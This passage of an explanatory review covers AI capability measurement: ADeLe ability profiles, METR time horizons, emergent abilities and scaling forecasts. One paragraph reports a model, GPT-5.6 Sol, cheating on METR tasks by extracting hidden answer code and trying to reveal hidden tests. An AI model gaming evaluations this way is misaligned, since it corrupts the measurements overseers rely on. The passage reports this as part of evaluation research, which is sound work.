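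ADeLe partly updates the findings on easy questions. The weaker models' success rates are often well below 100% even at level 0, and Zhou and colleagues explain that early models may not understand the task. This was less common among stronger models. The random forest predicted a better than 90% chance of success on fewer than 1% of the questions for GPT-3.5-Turbo, 35% for GPT-4o and 55% for o1. These predictions closely matched actual results, so the set of questions on which a model rarely fails had grown a great deal.

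That doesn't fully address the 2024 study. The set contains questions that are easy for the model but that people may not recognise as easy. The grading also marks nearly all answers as either correct or incorrect, so the curves can't show whether newer models still guess when they should decline to answer.

### Model size and reasoning training

Two of the three families allow a comparison by size. The table gives the share of all questions that each model answered correctly:

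| Llama parameters | Correct | Distilled model parameters | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 21.6% | 1.5 billion | 35.3% |
| 3 billion | 37.8% | 7 billion | 55.5% |
| 11 billion | 46.3% | 14 billion | 69.8% |
| 90 billion | 64.5% | 32 billion | 74.8% |
| 405 billion | 68.3% | – | – |

The Llama models gained about 6 percentage points for each doubling in size from 11 to 90 billion parameters, but less than 2 from 90 to 405 billion. The distilled models gained 14 points from 7 to 14 billion, then about 4 per doubling up to 32 billion.

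Raw scores flatten near 100%, or sooner if some answer keys are wrong, so Zhou and colleagues plotted abilities against model size as well. On nearly all 18 scales, abilities also rose less between the two largest models of each family, so the slowdown isn't just a result of scores approaching 100%.

This is still weak evidence for a general rule because it comes from one step in each of two families. In the Llama family, the last step multiplied the parameters by 4.5 and the one before by 8.2, so some of the difference in ability gains is expected. The largest Llama model also belongs to a slightly older release than the others. The distilled models all learned from R1, and the larger ones may have gained less because they were getting closer to R1's ability.

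The levels may also be unevenly spaced. If the step from 4 to 5 is bigger than the step from 2 to 3, gains that look smaller may not be. On the volume scale, half a level means about three times as much work, so a modest rise on the plot could be a large gain in practice.

Model size mattered most for knowledge. Reasoning models gained most in logic, quantitative reasoning, learning new abstractions and, to the researchers' surprise, modelling other minds. The distilled model with 14 billion parameters answered slightly more questions correctly than the Llama model with 405 billion. The two models also differ in their original training data, so reasoning training may not fully explain this result.

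The trend looks different when models are compared by release date instead of size. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* used ability scores for 21 models, the original 15 and six later ones, and averaged related scales into ten groups. The best score to date rose almost linearly over time in every group except attention, with no sign of levelling off. Developers changed the data, training methods and use of reasoning as well as size, so this result is compatible with smaller gains from adding parameters alone.

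The trend is least reliable for the most recent models. The leading models have passed level 5 on every scale, so their scores depend on how consistently they answer questions below their limit. The data also exclude Anthropic's Claude models and tasks that involve images or tools.

### Why reasoning tests disagree

Researchers have used some benchmarks to argue that language models can reason and others to argue that they can't. Zhou and colleagues rated the questions in several of these benchmarks and found that they test very different levels of reasoning. A distilled model with 14 billion parameters had a nearly perfect score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. It scored 61.8% on the easy half of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad-style problems, and 13.3% on the hard half.

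GSM8K's questions have low ratings for reasoning. Most questions in the easy half of OlymMATH are rated around level 3, and the hard half has more at level 4. This model's success curve is steepest in that range, so a small increase in demand causes a large drop in score. One model with one level of ability can therefore produce all three results.

A harder test doesn't necessarily require more reasoning. Developers often cite GPQA Diamond, the harder part of a set of expert-level science questions, as evidence of reasoning. Its questions require more knowledge than the rest of the set, but slightly less reasoning.

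The researchers apply the same argument to the puzzles of Shojaee and colleagues, where models' performance collapsed on larger versions of the Tower of Hanoi. They find that larger puzzles have higher ratings for volume, while the ratings for reasoning stay between about 2 and 4, and conclude that the collapse is an ordinary decline as the amount of work increases. This is a fair objection to the claim that the models weren't reasoning at all, but it doesn't explain why each move also seemed to become harder in the larger puzzles.

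### Tying the levels to human populations

From the start, the rubrics' levels were roughly tied to how many people could answer a question. At level *l*, a random group of 10^*l* people should have a more than 95% chance of including someone who can answer. This means about 3% of people can answer at level 2, and about 3 in 100,000 at level 5. These figures don't fit the knowledge scales well, because level 5 there means graduate study. Three in 100,000 would be about 240,000 people worldwide, and far more than that have studied a natural science at graduate level.

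*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) describes an attempt to correct this with data on how people actually perform. If a share *p* of the world's population can answer a question, its level is

L = −log_B(p)

The base B sets how much rarer success becomes with each level. A question that 1% of people can answer is at level 2 if B is 10, but at about level 4.2 if B is 3. The researchers estimate a separate base for each scale so that a given level means the same rarity on every scale.

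No test has been given to a sample of the world population, so the researchers start from five sources with narrower samples, including the international school tests PISA and TIMSS. They give a language model each question, a description of the people who took the test, and their success rate on that question. The model estimates the success rate for the world population, allowing for differences in age, schooling and language, and for how much people forget after leaving school.

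The researchers checked the method by having the model predict a full sample's results from those of a subgroup. With the best prompts, the errors were low and the order of difficulty mostly stayed the same. This test was much easier than the real task of predicting how the world's adults would do from schoolchildren's results, because the subgroup and the full sample took the same exam in similar conditions. There is no data to check the predictions for the world's adults. On the recalibrated scales, current AI is further ahead of people in knowledge than in other abilities.

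*Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* considers the extrapolation to all humanity too fragile and uses part of the same data directly. It takes 183 TIMSS questions for 13- and 14-year-olds and imagines a student who correctly answers every question that at least 20% of real students got right, and no others. This roughly represents a student at about the 80th percentile. The best models overtook this imaginary student between mid-2023 and mid-2024 on all seven groups of scales where the comparison was possible. The comparison is approximate because real students are less consistent than the imaginary one, which never fails a question below its limit and is therefore fully general in Hernández-Orallo's sense.

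### Matching profiles to jobs

In August 2026, Prunty and colleagues used ability profiles to ask which workplace tasks suit an AI system. They argue that employers need predictable failures more than high average scores. A company can give certain tasks to people if it knows the system fails only on those, but if failures are unpredictable, people have to check all its work, which removes much of the benefit of using it.

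The researchers wrote rubrics for a new set of 18 capabilities in four areas: memory, control of attention and goals, understanding of objects and space, and social communication. Employers can take these abilities for granted in adult applicants but not in AI systems. The researchers rated existing benchmark questions on these scales and used the results to profile six AI systems. They first tested whether the procedure could recover the known abilities of simulated systems.

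For the other half of the comparison, the researchers asked 410 employees in six occupational fields how important each capability was for their work. Employees know their own jobs, even if they may be poor judges of what an AI system can do. Their answers should also stay useful for longer than a judgment about any particular model.

Different kinds of work relied on much the same core abilities. The systems' scores varied more between capabilities than between model families, so which tasks a company gives to AI may matter more than which model family it buys.

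The employees rated importance but not difficulty. Rating every task for difficulty would have taken too long, and most jobs have no collection of tasks that a language model could rate instead. The suitability score therefore doesn't measure whether a system is good enough. Suppose memory is equally important in two jobs, but one needs level 2 and the other level 5. A system with a memory ability of 3 would get the same credit for memory in both, although it would probably cope with the first and fail at the second. The researchers recommend using the scores to choose which tasks to try out, then running a pilot before any real deployment.

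## Human working time as a measure of difficulty

The time skilled people take to complete a task can measure its difficulty without a rubric or a count of steps. It also allows comparisons between tasks that have nothing else in common. A task that takes two hours is twelve times as long as one that takes ten minutes, whatever the tasks involve. METR bases its time horizons on this measure, assuming that tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI systems. This assumption holds better for some kinds of work than for others.

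### From timing people to a time horizon

METR pays professionals to attempt its tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, explains that a task's length is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, so a task that one person finishes in one hour and another in four counts as two hours long. If METR has no reliable times for a task, it uses an expert's estimate or the time a tester needed while checking the task.

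METR then connects each model to a scaffold, software that lets the model run commands and see the results. The model makes six independent attempts at each task, and a program scores them. Reviewers examine any attempts that look like cheating and change the scores if necessary.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to success against the logarithm of human time. This is the earlier formula P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b), with *h* as the 50% horizon. Setting P to 0.8 and solving for *t* gives the 80% horizon:

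t = h / 4^(1/b)

The 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon if *b* is 1, but only a sixteenth if *b* is 0.5, which makes the curve flatter.

The agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they look fewer things up and often write a program in one go.

### The tasks

The original 170 tasks came from three sets. METR wrote one set for the study, with 66 single steps of software work that take people only seconds. The second set, HCAST, has longer tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The third, RE-Bench, has machine learning research problems that experts worked on for up to eight hours.

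One of the shortest tasks is to identify which of four files is a shell script, which a person can do from the file names in about three seconds. A task of about an hour is to work out the rules for converting data from one format to another from examples, then write a Python program that does it. A long task described in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a reader's review on emptysqua.re, is to speed up a Python program by making it use a graphics processor, which takes a specialist about eight hours.

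### Successive readings

METR has changed its tasks and its calculations several times, so horizons from different versions aren't directly comparable.

| Version | Tasks | 50% horizon of a leading model | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 170 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, about 50 minutes | About 7 months since 2019 |
| January 2026 | 228 | Claude Opus 4.5, 5 hours 20 minutes | 131 days since 2023, 89 days since 2024 |
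| After the March 2026 correction | 228 | Claude Mythos Preview, at least 16 hours | – |
| November 2026 | Longer and more open-ended tasks added | GPT-6 Astra, about a working week | About 3.6 months |

The first row comes from METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the time horizon. In January 2026, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, mostly to fix confusing instructions, faulty scoring or tasks that were easy to cheat on. It also switched to different testing software, which had less effect than the new tasks.

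The revision lowered the horizons of older models and raised those of newer ones. The horizon of the first version of GPT-4 fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, while GPT-5's rose from 138 to 214 and Opus 4.5's from 289 to 320. Opus 4.5's horizon was about 54 times GPT-4's on the old tasks and about 91 times on the revised ones. The models were the same, so the change of tasks added nearly one doubling to the measured gain.

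As a result, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 to 89. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but METR reused the old values for models from before 2023 instead of retesting them.

In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that stops a fitted curve from following the data too closely. Such a penalty tends to flatten the curve. If a model succeeds on most of the tasks, a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, which makes the estimated horizon too long. The correction cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, so the January figures for the strongest models are probably somewhat high.

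By then the tasks were becoming too easy. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the revised suite as nearly saturated. METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks it solves to estimate the model's horizon, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives its horizon as 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. This was twice the estimate for GPT-5.2, released two months earlier, but Lee points out that the apparent acceleration could be a statistical artifact. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

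In June, GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated the model's attempts to cheat. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same kind of scaffold. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer, and in another its intermediate submissions contained code to reveal the hidden tests. If METR counts such attempts as successes, the horizon includes tasks that the model never solved as intended, but counting them as failures may leave out tasks that it could have solved honestly.

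METR published its next major update on 20 November 2026. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of coverage by MIT Technology Review, reports that the new suite has more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones.

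The horizon of about a working week and the doubling time of 3.6 months (about 110 days) both come from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites The Information. The doubling time is longer than January's 89 days, but this doesn't show that progress has slowed, since the tasks have changed again and the two figures may cover different periods. METR's original paper found a doubling time of seven months, although both news accounts say its plot showed a doubling about every four months.

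METR describes the growth as exponential because an exponential curve fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would have risen steeply towards infinity. It has not fitted an S-shaped trend because it sees no sign of slowing, and without one, small differences in the data would produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

METR plots horizons against release dates, so none of these readings shows how much a given increase in compute lengthens the horizon. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, a response to the Mythos result, Marcus says he thinks much of the recent advance probably came from tools such as code interpreters and automatic checks rather than from larger models. He doesn't measure how much the tools contributed, but a rising horizon is compatible with his view.

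### The 50% bar

Marcus's main objection is to the success rate. A model that fails half the time isn't reliable, he argues, and reliability has been the central problem with generative AI. The 80% horizons are certainly much shorter. These are the figures METR first published for four models on the original tasks, with the steepness *b* that each pair implies:

| Model (all 2025) | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio | Implied *b* |
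|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 3.9 | 1.0 |
| o3 | 92 min | 20 min | 4.6 | 0.9 |
| GPT-5 | 137 min | 25 min | 5.5 | 0.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 27 min | 10.7 | 0.6 |

*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a forum comment that links to METR's report, gives the figures for o3 and GPT-5. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives those for Opus 4.5. From the first model to the last, the 50% horizon grew almost fivefold, while the 80% horizon didn't even double. The newer models succeeded on much longer tasks but still failed on many short ones, which makes them more capable and less general in Hernández-Orallo's sense.

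However, four models are too few to establish a trend, and the confidence interval for Opus 4.5's 50% horizon ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes. Over its whole series, METR finds that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown in very similar ways.

Marcus also rejects the idea that Mythos "broke" the graph, arguing that METR's tasks leave plenty of room to measure progress at 80% or 95% success. He is probably right about 80%. If Mythos's 80% horizon is a small fraction of its 50% horizon, as it was for earlier models, it falls in a range of task lengths where METR has many more tasks.

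At higher success rates, the relevant tasks become very short. METR explains that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more of these tasks, that reliable human times for them are hard to get, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. The estimate would also depend heavily on the choice of curve. Extending METR's curve for Opus 4.5 to 99% success gives a horizon of about 7 seconds, and the Weibull curve that Ord considered would put it far lower. METR expects horizons at high success rates to follow a similar trend to those at lower rates, but it hasn't measured them.

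Even on tasks near its 50% horizon, a model can succeed every time on some and fail every time on others. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, a range that includes the model's 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of these tasks, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### How well human time predicts difficulty

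Those results also show the limits of human time as a measure of difficulty. GPT-5's success rate ranged from 0% to 100% on tasks that take humans about two hours, so other features of the tasks must matter a great deal.

A task can take a long time because it is tedious, even if no part of it is hard. METR tries to exclude such tasks by requiring that a task can't easily be split into independent pieces. A thousand one-hour math problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Searching a text of ten million words for a few facts doesn't count as a long task either, because many people could each search a part. METR's typical long task is more like repairing a complex system in which each fix reveals a new problem, so the programmer has to remember what they have already tried.

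This rule can't remove all the tedium. A person may spend most of a two-hour task reading documentation that a model already knows from training, which makes the task easier for the model than its length suggests. ADeLe handles this case better because it has a separate scale for volume. Visual puzzles like those in ARC-AGI-2 are harder for models than their length suggests.

In some domains, the time a person needs to complete a task predicts very little about its difficulty. Someone answering a question about a two-hour video spends most of the time watching it, but the answer may depend on one short scene. A question about a five-minute video could require much more understanding. The first question would still look far harder if difficulty were measured by human working time, but only because its video is longer.

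METR found similar exponential trends in several other domains, but the horizons differed between domains. It expects them to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. If the range were three orders of magnitude, a model with a horizon of ten hours in one kind of work could have a horizon of 36 seconds in another. A horizon measured on software tasks therefore can't be treated as a general limit on the length of tasks that AI can do.

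### Errors in the human times

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin accuses METR of basing its human completion times on a very small and biased sample of its own peers. METR describes its contractors as skilled professionals with an average of about five years' relevant experience, most of whom attended one of the world's top 100 universities. That description indicates that they were qualified, but doesn't show that they were representative of people who do such work.

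The contractors were also new to the projects they worked on. METR compares them to new hires or freelancers, and thinks they probably took longer than an experienced employee would. A model's two-hour horizon may therefore correspond to tasks that would take such an employee much less than two hours.

Leaving out failed attempts has the opposite effect. If ten people try a task and only the three fastest finish, the average includes only those three, and the task looks shorter than it would be for a typical contractor. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, finds that accounting for failed attempts would raise models' horizons by 28–47%.

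The same reanalysis tests how much other errors could change the results. Including the uncertainty in the human times widens the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. If the people METR timed were all faster or slower than usual by as much as individuals typically differ from one another, the horizons would be wrong by a factor of 2.3. A model with a reported horizon of 10 hours could then have a true horizon of about 4 or 23 hours.

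The doubling time changed by at most 10% in every version of the analysis. This is because an error that doubles every human time also doubles every model's horizon, so the ratio between an old model's horizon and a new one's stays the same. A biased sample therefore distorts METR's trend only if the bias changes with task length.

The trend could change if METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, but ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data. Suppose the recorded time for a ten-minute task is right, but a task recorded as eight hours would have taken a typical contractor 16. A series of models that appears to have progressed from ten-minute to eight-hour tasks would actually have reached 16-hour tasks, one more doubling in the same period, so the published trend would be too slow.

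Many of the longest tasks have no measured human time. The January suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14 in the original, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the lengths of the other 26. The extra tasks made the horizons more precise. For Opus 4.5, the top of the confidence interval fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate. But the interval is calculated as if the task lengths were known, so it doesn't account for the possibility that people may be bad at estimating how long a three-day task will take.

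The newest models succeed on tasks in this range, and the tasks added in November also have estimated lengths. Growth would look too slow if the estimates were systematically low, and too fast if they were high. Paying several experts to spend a week on each task would show whether the estimates are accurate, but it would be expensive.

### Tidy tasks and real work

Witkin also argues that the tasks are so unrealistic that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. He quotes METR's own list of how the tasks differ from real work. A program has to be able to score every task, which leaves little room for value judgments. The agent never has to coordinate or compete with other agents, few tasks require it to economise on a scarce resource, and very few penalise a single mistake.

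METR accepts most of this. It reports that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance fell substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of by automatic tests. It also says that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can automate all jobs.

The remaining disagreement is about the trend. If realistic conditions shortened every model's horizon by the same factor, METR's doubling time would still apply to real work. But if real work depends on abilities that improve more slowly than coding, its horizon will fall further behind coding's. Newsroom America gives a reason to expect this. Developers have made much of their progress in coding and mathematics through reinforcement learning, which is easiest to apply where a program can check the answer.

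The November update includes tasks that need more judgment. In one, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's researchers found none of the designs useful. In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. In September, METR had already used a set of conceptual arguments as one of five tasks in its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5.

Performance on the test-design task has improved. METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". This is hard to reconcile with Faisal's statement that no model cleared the bar on judgment-heavy work, or with the finding that none of the designs was useful, unless a design can clear the bar without being useful. A few verbal grades also aren't enough to show whether judgment is improving faster or more slowly than coding. Matt Putz, who co-wrote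 the update, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models did poorly on open-ended work. The same week, OpenAI reported that its models do worse on tasks from its own employees than on METR's original tasks. Witkin is therefore right that METR's horizons overstate what models can do in much real work, but this evidence doesn't show that the trend is meaningless.

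### Comparing costs instead of times

METR has also tried a measure that doesn't sort tasks by length. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes this measure, the "expenditure horizon", as the budget at which a person and an AI agent achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value than the person only below that budget.

The first test was the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR used interviews with two leading contributors and an AI model's estimates to calculate that each further 1% reduction took about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. Most of the contributors' time went into ideas that failed. METR's usual task times leave out unsuccessful attempts, so they would miss this kind of work if the person gave up.

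Six models then tried to improve on a record from March 2026, with up to $10,000 to spend per run. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 improved it by about 1% and 1.5%, whereas $10,000 of human work would improve it by about 4% at METR's estimated rate. The models' expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300.

This measure can give partial credit, and it includes the cost of experiments as well as labor. But METR calls its estimate of human costs very uncertain, and the results so far cover only one contest, whose starting point many people had already optimised. They show that agents could make cheap early gains on a hard problem and then fall behind people as the budget grew. A single pass or fail on a 16-hour task would not show this pattern.

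## Gains from larger training runs at each level of difficulty

Researchers can separate the effect of a larger training run from the effects of better data, methods and tools only if they know each model's training compute and compare the models on easy and hard tasks separately. The best-controlled experiment of this kind used a board game.

### Larger boards in Hex

In Hex, two players take turns placing tokens on a rhombic board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. The rules are the same on every board, but the game gets harder as the board grows. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) used AlphaZero, a method in which a program learns by playing against itself, to train about 200 agents on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. He rated them on the Elo scale used in chess, where the gap between two ratings predicts how often the stronger player wins.

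On each board, agents played no better than randomly until training compute passed a threshold. Their ratings then rose by about 500 points for every tenfold increase in compute and levelled off at perfect play. During the rise, an agent with twice its opponent's compute won about two-thirds of their games.

Each step up in board size required four times as much compute to beat random play and seven times as much to play perfectly. Perfect play on the 9×9 board therefore took about 118,000 times as much compute as on the 3×3 board. Each extra unit of compute improved play less than the one before, but agents still reached perfect play on every board.

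Jones assumed that ratings rise at the same rate on all boards. Jones's formula, when fitted only to small boards, accurately predicted the results on larger ones. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) cites similar scaling in Connect Four and Pentago. However, board games are a favourable case because self-play gives an agent unlimited practice and the winner is always clear.

### Sudden jumps and the scoring rule

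Language models at first seemed much less predictable. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. They argued that nobody can predict such abilities just by extrapolating from smaller models. If so, flat scores on a hard task are weak evidence of how the next, larger model will perform.

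In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that apparent jumps can come from the researcher's choice of metric. One of their examples was addition. As models grew, Quanta Magazine explains, they got more and more of the digits right. A scoring rule that accepts only fully correct answers hides this progress. If a sum has a five-digit answer and errors in the digits are independent, the two ways of scoring compare as follows:

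| Digits right | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole answers right | 3% | 8% | 17% | 33% | 59% |

Each gain of 10 percentage points in accuracy on individual digits raises the score for whole answers by more than the previous gain did, from 5 points for the first to 26 for the last.

Later work found jumps that this argument doesn't explain. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) replaced right-or-wrong scoring on two multiple-choice exams with the probability that a model gave the correct answer. Scores still began to rise only after the training loss fell below a certain point.

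*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports that small models trained on addition fell into two groups, depending on the random seed. The groups remained when the researchers used a continuous measure of error. Two training runs of the same size can therefore produce very different results, and a researcher who trains only one model of each size may mistake the effect of the seed for a size threshold.

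Some tasks also require a minimum model size. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) reports that a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can solve a certain retrieval problem only if it has enough layers, and that harder versions need more. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' inner workings, concludes that the choice of metric explains some, but not all, reported jumps in performance.

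### Opposite trends behind a flat average

Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, proposed another explanation, in which the trends on easy and hard questions cancel each other out. They tested 56 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with 14,042 questions, and sorted the questions into ten groups by difficulty. They scored each answer as −(1 − p)², where p is the probability the model assigned to the correct option. A perfect answer scores 0, and an even guess among four options scores −0.56.

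As training compute increased, scores on the hardest questions first fell and then rose. On the easiest questions they rose, fell, and then rose again steadily. The average stayed flat while the two trends offset each other, and jumped once both were rising. Invented accuracy figures for four models of increasing size show the effect:

| | Smallest | Second | Third | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
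| Easy questions | 30% | 40% | 35% | 61% |
| Hard questions | 20% | 10% | 15% | 35% |
| Average | 25% | 25% | 25% | 48% |

A larger model can do worse on a hard question if it has learned enough to choose a plausible wrong answer. One MMLU question asks where, under the second law of thermodynamics, heat "doesn't flow from". On average, smaller models gave a probability of 29% to an option that would be right without the "doesn't", and only 18% to the correct one, which is worse than guessing. Wu and Lo suggest that performance dips on easy questions because medium-sized models overfit their training data, and that larger ones recover.

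The sorting method may have produced part of this pattern. Questions counted as hard if models below the jump had done badly on them. The smallest models guess almost evenly, so the sorting depends mostly on the somewhat larger ones. Questions that those models got confidently wrong end up in the hard group, which makes scores in that group seem to fall as model size increases. The sorting can't explain why scores on hard questions later rose, because it didn't use results from models above the jump.

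Wu and Lo also used the split between easy and hard questions to forecast the jump. They fitted a separate curve to each group, using only models below the jump, and averaged the two. On three test sets, the average predicted the later rise better than a single S-curve did. But they chose the form of each curve after seeing the patterns, so the forecasts were not a fully independent test. Their results also cover only multiple-choice questions, where a model can score worse than chance by preferring a wrong option.

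### Scaling curves for single questions

Newer studies fit difficulty and compute together. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Scaling Laws*, combined scaling laws with item response theory. They used 6,612 saved versions of models from different stages of training and 37,682 multiple-choice questions. In their data, ability rose in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute C:

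θ = a·log C + b

The predicted probability of a correct answer to a question of difficulty z is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−d(θ − z)))

where d is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The odds of success are then proportional to C^(a·d). More compute therefore multiplies the odds by the same factor on easy and hard questions, as long as d is the same. If a·d is 0.3, a tenfold increase in compute doubles the odds, though the gain in percentage points still depends on how close success is to 50%.

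Truong and colleagues then split each benchmark into an easy half and a hard half. They estimated the models' abilities from the easy half alone and used them to predict the scaling curve on the hard half, with low average error. They also predicted results on a harder science test from results on an easier one.

The largest of these models had only a billion parameters. The method also requires an estimate of each hard question's difficulty, based on earlier models' answers, so it can't predict results on questions that no model has yet been able to answer. The researchers found no useful trend with it on three benchmarks, which they attribute to nearly all the questions being equally difficult.

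van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, found a way to measure progress on problems that small models almost never solve. They gave models part of a worked solution, either its opening or the whole text with some words hidden. The more they revealed, the easier the problem became. They then fitted a single S-shaped surface to accuracy at every combination of model size and hint level, and read off the prediction for no hint at all.

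The main test used Delphi, a series of models trained with 3×10¹⁸ to 10²³ operations. Without hints, every model trained with fewer than 10²² operations scored between 0.5% and 2% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. With half the words of the solution visible, every model trained with at least 9×10¹⁸ operations scored above 7%, and larger models generally did better. The smaller models had also been improving with scale, but the test without hints was too hard to show it.

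The largest Delphi model scored 25.9% without hints. The researchers predicted this score to within 3 percentage points using only models trained with up to 10²⁰ operations, a thousandth of the largest model's compute. For this forecast they used a different kind of hint, in which a stronger model that has seen the solution influences each word the tested model writes. A standard curve fitted to the same smaller models without hints predicted a score 13 points too low.

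Standard curves can also be far too optimistic. One fitted to the two smallest Qwen2.5 models predicted that the 32-billion-parameter model would score nearly 100% on competition mathematics, but the model scored 12%. The forecast that used partial solutions as hints was off by 3 points. Across all the model families and benchmarks, using hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

A near-zero score on hard problems is therefore poor evidence that scaling has stopped working. As in Hex, making a task harder mostly shifted the curve towards more compute. However, Delphi is the only one of the five families that developers trained as a series with a single recipe. The forecasts also depended on averaging several training runs at each size. With one run per size, the average error on Delphi rose from 3.3 points to 10.2. The method needs a worked solution to every problem, so it cannot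 be used on problems that nobody has solved.

### The Survival Game projection

Zhan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) make a much bleaker forecast in *Intelligence Test*. They begin with a thought experiment called the Survival Game. Members of a species enter a room one at a time and answer a question. Anyone who gives a wrong answer vanishes, and the species passes if at least one member survives. They measure the species' intelligence at the task by the number of failures before the first success.

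To apply this to AI, they rank all possible answers by the score a model gives them. If the correct answer is in 40th place, the model has failed 39 times. Over many questions, the chance of exactly x failures often falls roughly as x^(−α). The larger the decay rate α, the rarer long runs of failure become. The paper defines three levels:

| Level | Decay rate α | Average number of failures | Variance |
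|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | 2 or less | Infinite | Infinite |
| Capable | Between 2 and 3 | Finite | Infinite |
| Autonomous | Above 3 | Finite | Finite |

A system at the Capable level usually finds an answer with a practical amount of resources, but that amount varies too much for the system to work unsupervised. A system at the Autonomous level finds answers reliably. A network that reads handwritten digits came close to the Autonomous level. Most systems for vision, search and writing were at the Limited level, while the best models were approaching the Capable level in mathematics and coding.

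The researchers then plotted the decay rate against the number of parameters, both on logarithmic scales, fitted a straight line, and extended it to a decay rate of 3, the start of the Autonomous level. The line reached that rate at about 10¹⁸ parameters for mathematics, law and coding, about 10²¹ for knowledge questions and for writing medical or academic papers, and 10²⁶ for general language tasks.

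By one estimate, the graphics processors needed just to load a model with 10²⁶ parameters would cost 40 million times Apple's market value. If the largest trainable model had a trillion parameters in 2025 and that number doubled every 18 months, developers would reach 10²⁶ parameters in about 70 years.

To make this projection, the researchers fitted the line to Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, a 144-fold range, and extended it by a further factor of about 10¹⁵. Over that distance, a small change in slope greatly changes the projected model size. For example, if the decay rate is 1.5 at 10¹¹ parameters and the line reaches 3 at 10²⁶, a line twice as steep from the same starting point would reach 3 at about 3×10¹⁸.

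The slope could also be wrong in the other direction. On several tasks, the larger models fell below the straight line. Zhan and colleagues kept the line because they hoped better training would restore the trend. This bend is evidence of diminishing returns to parameters, consistent with the ADeLe results.

Parameter count is also the wrong input for forecasting progress in general, because a forecast based on one model family's parameter counts can't account for better data, algorithms or reasoning. In ADeLe, a small reasoning model slightly outscored the largest Llama model. The Survival Game fit includes no reasoning models, and the test ranks a model's immediate guesses without letting it work out an answer first.

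Another problem with the figure of 10²⁶ is that the "general" task is to predict the next word of ordinary web pages. After "My sister lives in", many place names would be sensible, but the test accepts only the one in the original text. A system with a perfect command of language would still fail often. The researchers acknowledge that using one reference answer can overstate the number of failures, yet they use the result to estimate when AI will be autonomous. If the text is unpredictable enough, no number of parameters will bring the decay rate to 3.

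The difficulty levels are also partly a matter of convention. A model has a finite vocabulary, so the average and variance of its number of failures are always finite. Zhan and colleagues treat a very large number of failures as infinite, and measure the decay rate between 10 and 100 failures, where a power law fits the data well. This range leaves out the first few guesses, which matter most to anyone using the model.

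### Returns to reinforcement learning

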